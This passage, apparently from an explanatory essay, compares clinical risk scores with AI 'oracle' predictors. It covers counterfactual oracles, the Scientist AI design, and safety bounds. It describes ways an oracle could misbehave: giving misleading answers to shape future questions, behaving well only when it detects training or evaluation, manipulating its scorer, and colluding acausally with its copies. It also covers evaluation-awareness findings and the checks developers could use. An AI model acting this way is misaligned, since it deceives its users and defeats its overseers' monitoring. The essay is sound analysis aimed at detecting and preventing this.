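The rule gives a simpler answer if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome, and a range never leads to an outcome outside those its individual values would produce. The answer then runs from the outcome with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach. For company 20 in the toy market, if investors respond to the midpoint of a range, the answer would be "6 to 10.5". The company would then make 9.15, within that range.

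The rule removes the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers, but the designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the wider variant. The rule also takes f as given. An oracle that misjudged how people would react, or had learned to misstate it, would report the wrong set. Most values of f are hard to check, because we observe an outcome only for the answer the oracle publishes. Heitzig lists estimating the other values as an open question.

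He also needs the forecast he objects to. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every set that meets his condition includes the outcome that occurs if the oracle gives no answer. His oracle must still predict that outcome, even though the prediction is no longer its whole answer.

### Publishing an answer as an intervention

The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues keeps single-number answers but separates predicting from choosing. Its predictor, Q, estimates

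Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

This is the probability of y in context x if the system publishes q. The *do* means that q is imposed from outside. Without it, the predictor might treat an answer of 90% as a clue that the startup was already strong. With the *do*, publishing 90% can change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones.

Each possible answer then has one correct prediction. In the toy market, company 20 makes 7.8 if the system publishes 6, 10.5 if it publishes 10.5, and 6 if it publishes nothing. The predictor can learn all of these without choosing among them. This seems to be the clinical method with a published answer in place of a drug.

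Separate code, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It looks for an answer that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

If several answers do, the scaffold must choose by explicit rules that people can audit. If none does, it can publish the one that comes closest. Bengio and colleagues would accept, for example, rules based on calibration or a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

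For the founder, that preference depends on what counts as harm. If harm means the startup failing, the scaffold publishes 90%, and the startup probably succeeds. If harm means investors losing their savings, the best answer is less clear, because a 90% forecast attracts more money that still has a one-in-ten chance of being lost. Bengio and colleagues accept that the scaffold makes a real choice, provided that its rule is stated openly. Heitzig offers his own rule as a tie-break that doesn't favour any outcome, though he notes that it produces a set of answers, while the scaffold publishes one.

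Heitzig attributes the idea of asking only counterfactual questions to a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues and to *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (March 2026). The overview does favour counterfactual questions during training, but these ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, even though it might in fact answer differently. This is essentially the question in the later Scientist AI paper. Because it supposes that the system gives an answer, the objection about deleted answers applies only to the counterfactual oracle. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest choosing among consistent predictions by taking one that "commits the least about the future", which is similar in spirit to Heitzig's smallest set.

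### When "do nothing" is the right baseline

The objection is persuasive in the founder's case, but a false premise isn't always a fault. When a doctor prescribes a statin, "no statin" becomes false for that patient, but the doctor needed to know the untreated risk to make the decision. Any comparison of options includes at least one that won't happen. Whether assuming that option is a fault depends on whether the person deciding could have chosen it.

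Engineers who have read a warning about a dam can still choose not to repair it, so the 80% chance that an unrepaired dam fails describes one of their options. The 60% chance of failure when nobody reads the warning doesn't describe an option, because they have already read it. For a warning, "what happens if we do nothing?" is therefore the right baseline, as long as "nothing" means no repair rather than no forecast. The founder has no equivalent option, because she can't decide that a forecast of 10% won't affect her and her investors.

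A forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer is useful to someone who decides before anyone has read it. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design decides at this point, comparing publishing an answer with withholding it. Bengio and colleagues caution that this comparison treats withholding as the safe choice, and that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is itself risky, as it would be with the dam.

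A forecast that assumes no one will read it is also a good approximation when the reader has too little influence to change the outcome. Someone who privately reads a profit forecast and buys ten shares won't change the company's profit. The table extends this reasoning to the other cases, though none of these papers presents it in this form.

| Question | Suitable forecast |
|---|---|
| Should we treat this patient, or repair this dam? | The outcome under each action, including none |
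| Should we add a new prevention programme to usual care? | No-score risk, and the risk with the programme added |
| Should the system publish this answer? | The outcome if it publishes the answer, and if it stays silent |
| What should a company budget for once its profit forecast is public? | A self-consistent forecast, with a warning if there are others |
| What will happen, if I read the answer privately and can't affect the outcome? | The outcome if nobody reads the answer |

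### More forecasts need more data

Positivity has to hold for every option someone wants forecast, not only for going untreated or unread. With 100 cases of each of two options, and risks near 50%, the estimated difference in risk is uncertain by about 14 percentage points. Five treatments that a patient may or may not have make 32 combinations, few of which will be common in the records. Sperrin and colleagues assume that treatments work through a few risk factors, so they don't need data on every combination.

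An oracle has many more options. If it answers in steps of 10%, it has 12 options, which are 11 answers and silence. If it can also report any range between those values, it has 67 options, and if it can report any set of them, it has 2,048. At 100 cases per option, it would need 1,200, 6,700 or 204,800 cases for every kind of question.

It could manage with fewer by assuming that similar answers have similar effects, but finding the self-consistent answers can require great precision. In the founder's example, the chance of success exceeds the forecast by less than half a percentage point for every forecast between 80% and 90%. An oracle that underestimated that chance by half a point would find no self-consistent answer near 80% or 90%, and would be left with an answer of about 10%. Estimating a probability of 85% to within half a point takes nearly 20,000 cases, but the founder has only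 one startup. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem.

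## Where the comparison fails: predictors that could have aims

A clinical score such as QRISK3 is a fixed formula, and no part of it represents the doctor who will read the result. A capable AI predictor, however, could learn from its training data that it is an AI system, that people will read its answers, and how they are likely to react. It could then choose answers for their effects. Here, a predictor has an aim if it tends to pick the answers that lead to a particular result, even if it has nothing like a human wish. Medical statisticians don't have to worry about predictors with aims, so their methods don't address them.

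### Many predictors fit the same data

Random erasures ensure that the training data measure the right quantity, which is what happens when nobody reads the answer. But many predictors fit those data equally well, and they may behave differently once people read their answers. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes mainly consider an oracle trained on historical records. Like a language model's training text, these records can't determine whether the oracle will later take its influence into account. The table shows three rules an oracle might learn, applied to company 20 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market. The company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and a lottery erases one in ten new answers.

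| What the oracle has learned to do | Answer for a past year | Answer for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the profit if nobody reads the answer | 6 | 6 |
| Predict the profit that will actually occur | 6 | About 9.5 |
| Get the best total score over all questions | 6 | 6, unless another answer would lead people to ask easier questions |

An oracle that predicts the actual profit answers 9.5 because people will read its answer nine times in ten. Training on old records could produce any of the three rules. Training on erased answers is better because when the lottery erases an answer of 9.5, its squared error is about 12, and training will correct it.

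An oracle that tries to get the best total score is harder to rule out. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *myopic* if it considers only the current question. An oracle that maximized its total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimized its total error would do best if people stopped asking questions. Either might give a misleading answer to change what people ask later. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce a myopic oracle by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

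Erasures discourage frequent misbehaviour much more than rare misbehaviour. Suppose an oracle gives misleading answers to 10 questions in a million, and the lottery erases 1% of answers. The chance that the lottery erases none of those 10 is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Christiano's guarantee that training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest doesn't help much, since 10 answers in a million aren't a noticeable difference. Those 10 answers could still do great harm if they concerned high-stakes questions.

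Even a myopic oracle might learn either to report its honest estimate or to maximize its expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, both lead to the same forecast as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. But suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% are both self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so an oracle that maximizes its score will publish 80%. Honest reporting doesn't favor either forecast. Rubi and Johannes think training favors honest reporting because it is simpler. Both kinds of oracle have to work out the probabilities, but the score-maximizer also has to calculate which forecast will score best.

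Clinical formulas are underspecified too, like the straight line and the doubling curve in the earlier blood-pressure example. But those formulas differed only in the risk they predicted, and neither could give one patient a wrong score in order to influence which patients came next.

### Influence without a plan

A predictor can come to exploit its influence even without any model of the world. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a learning program can reduce its error either by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict.

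In one test, the program forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2 per round. Always forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

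Ordinary learning programs almost never took this shortcut. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs in large populations often took the shortcut, although each one still learned only from its error in the current round. The selection step favoured programs whose earlier forecasts had made their later rounds easier.

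Moving the programs between copies of the test environment mostly solved the problem, because a different program then benefited from the easier round. But this did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster.

A hospital that keeps the most accurate of several risk scores is also selecting among predictors, so this danger isn't unique to AI. But versions of an oracle could differ in many more ways than a few risk formulas do, which would give selection more variation to act on.

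### Can a predictor tell when nobody will read its answer?

If an oracle could tell which answers the lottery would erase, it could make those accurate and use the others to influence people, and its training record would still look perfect.

Language models can already often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognize a test.

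A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Researchers can sometimes find the distinction between tests and real use in a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using only this activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7.

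These results are less worrying for erasures, because an erased question is a real question, while tests often look different from real use. If the lottery takes place after the oracle has answered, nothing in the question can reveal the lottery's result.

An oracle could still get a clue that it is in training when developers later train it on an erased answer. To do this, they may run the question through the network again with *dropout*, which randomly blocks part of the network's internal activity. *Research*, a web page from LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, summarizes experiments in which language models could detect and locate dropout or added noise, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to tell that it is in training. If so, an oracle might learn to answer differently with dropout than without it. Developers could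 remove this particular clue by running the network the same way in training and in use.

### Answers in words and the scorer that marks them

A forecast in whole percentage points has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. If each word of a 500-word report carries 5 bits, the report carries 2,500 bits. A single number can still move a market, but a predictor can't use it to flatter readers or make an argument. In a report, the predictor can emphasize some facts and leave out others, which can mislead readers even if every sentence is true.

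The words in a prediction may also come from someone else. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the research report that would appear in three years if nobody read the oracle's answer. If a hostile AI would write that report, an accurate prediction delivers that AI's message to today's readers, even if the oracle has no aims of its own.

Written answers are also harder to score safely than numerical forecasts. Only the automatic scorer reads an erased answer, so it must be as hard to manipulate as the people it replaces. A numerical forecast needs only a simple scorer. For example, operators can record a company's profit before the scorer receives the forecast, and a few lines of code can then calculate the squared error.

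If the oracle can interfere with the scorer, its reward will favour doing so. Suppose company 20's profit has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. An honest forecast of 6 then has an expected squared error of 4, while an answer that got the scorer to record the forecast as the actual profit would have an error of zero. A written report would probably need another language model as its scorer, and the oracle could learn to write reports that get high scores from that model without being accurate.

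Nobody would notice, because nobody reads erased answers. Rubi and Johannes describe a version in which the answer stays hidden only until the outcome is known. Operators could then check the scoring, but people would again read the oracle's answers.

A clinical risk score can also influence the outcomes used to evaluate it. A doctor who has seen a high score may order more tests and so find more disease, which makes the score appear more accurate. But the formula doesn't become better at producing this effect unless developers use those outcomes to refit or select it.

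### Predictors that reason about one another

In the earlier two-firm example, each oracle gradually learned to include the other's influence in its forecasts. Capable oracles might do this immediately by predicting each other's forecasts. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's answer then depends on its prediction of the other's, and the two may reach a self-consistent forecast.

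Asking about a world in which the oracle doesn't exist may not help. The oracle could infer that people who needed an answer would build another oracle, and it might then try to predict the second oracle's answer.

An oracle might also treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose. Suppose 100 copies each answer one question. Exaggerating adds 1 point to a copy's own error but takes 0.05 points off the error of each of the other 99. A copy that considers only the effects of its own answer won't exaggerate, because that would only raise its error. But if all the copies exaggerate, each copy's error falls by 3.95 points, because the other 99 take off 4.95 and its own exaggeration adds 1. A copy that assumes the others will choose as it does will therefore exaggerate. Rubi and Johannes call such an oracle *acausal*, and they warn that this kind of reasoning can undo the benefits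 of myopia.

A very simple program can do something similar by mistake. In another of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always yields 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's payoff by 1. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's payoff, so it should always defect. With Q-learning, a standard method, it instead cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program rarely changed its move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the program credited its current move with a payoff that came from its previous one. A statistician would call this confounding, because the previous move affected both the current move and the payoff.

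### Training that takes no account of consequences

The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues is meant to avoid training a predictor to have aims. It uses *consequence-invariant training*, in which nothing rewards or selects the predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Developers can't reward answers that users liked or keep the version whose published forecasts came true most often. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

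Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry. In their earlier example, a predictor's forecasts can push a number up or down. If the number starts at 0 and both directions are equally likely beforehand, every possible predictor has a mirror image with up and down swapped. Consequence-invariant training must treat the two alike, so it can't favour a predictor that steers the number toward 10 over one that steers it toward −10.

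The symmetry doesn't protect against a predictor that steers the number toward 0, because that predictor is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They also note that developers would find it hard to certify the property by observing a system's behaviour.

Removing the reward for influence is also different from penalizing influence. Many predictors still fit the data, so training could produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit that probability.

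### The safety bound

They start with a harmful event that the designers choose, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if publishing its answers, even after the guardrail has withheld some of them, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with publishing nothing. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) The bound is

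P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to *loss bands*, which are groups of predictors with nearly the same training error.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the developers have only set the network's parameters at random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band.

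If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion for the same R_shell, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies.

The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training ends in a band times the dangerous share of that band. That share is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and the chances add up to 1, so the probability is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

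The bound is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this without proving it. They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose harming 100 users would require 100 wrong safety judgments per user, and 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

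Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers. A single mistaken generalization, such as treating flattery as always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had learned that mistake, about 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument weakens if the harmful errors follow patterns that are common among predictors with similar training error.

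They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no direct signal pointing toward dangerous predictors. Training might still favour them indirectly, for example if it favours compact solutions and a general ability to plan is a compact way of answering many kinds of question. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow loss band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

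Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches its target, the Bayesian posterior. If the guardrail works well enough with that ideal estimate, the system is safe in the limit. This result doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor earlier in training.

Their guarantees don't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. They leave interacting predictors to future work, so the problem of oracles that reason about one another remains open. The design also needs a system to convert raw text into observations and attributed claims. They give requirements for this system but no finished method.

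Critics outside the project also object that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the predictor might correctly recommend building an AI agent to do the research. The guardrail would have to detect the danger, or people would have to reject the advice.

A predictor can learn some causal relationships from a fixed dataset, because the dataset can include randomized trials that people have already run, and the order of events rules out some explanations. Another objection, that a predictor can't learn what causes what without experiments of its own, is therefore too strong. But as the frailty example showed, some causal questions stay open however many records analysts collect. A rival system that could run its own experiments would have an advantage on those questions.

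### What AI developers can do that clinics can't

AI developers have several practical advantages over clinics. Software can run the lottery after an oracle has answered and then hide the answer from everyone. A clinic has to persuade doctors to work without a score, and it can't make them forget what they learned from earlier scores.

Operators can also keep exact records of each question and answer, the oracle's version, the chance of erasure and which accounts opened the answer. These records will show which answers the system released but, as in a clinic, not how much an answer influenced people's decisions.

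Operators can use these records to check the lottery. Because the lottery is held after the oracle answers, erased and published answers to similar questions should differ only by chance. Suppose they compare 5,000 of each and find warnings in 20% of the published answers but 16% of the erased ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.6 percentage points, so either the lottery isn't random or the oracle has some clue about its result. This check wouldn't detect a handful of misleading answers.

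Developers can also ask identical copies of an oracle the same question, telling one copy that the lottery will erase its answer and another that thousands of investors will read it. An oracle that ignores its influence should forecast 6 for company 20 both times. If the second copy answers 9.5, the developers know that it is taking its readers into account. A clinic can't test a doctor this way, by showing the same patient once with a score and once without, because the doctor would remember the first visit. If an oracle fails the test, that is stronger evidence than if it passes, because a capable oracle might recognize the test.

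Researchers could test for underspecification directly by training ten oracles on the same erased answers from different random starting points, then comparing their answers to new questions. Large disagreement would show that the training data did not determine how an oracle behaves. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all ten might have learned the same bad rule.

Rubi and Johannes warn that training on erased answers can be expensive and slow. That is true when the questions are important or take years to resolve, but many routine questions resolve within a day. If a delivery company asks an oracle 10,000 questions a day about the next day's parcel deliveries, erasing 1% of the answers gives 100 training cases a day. After 103 days, the oracle's operators would have about as many cases as the pre-eclampsia holdout, and the company would have planned a small part of its work without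 a forecast.
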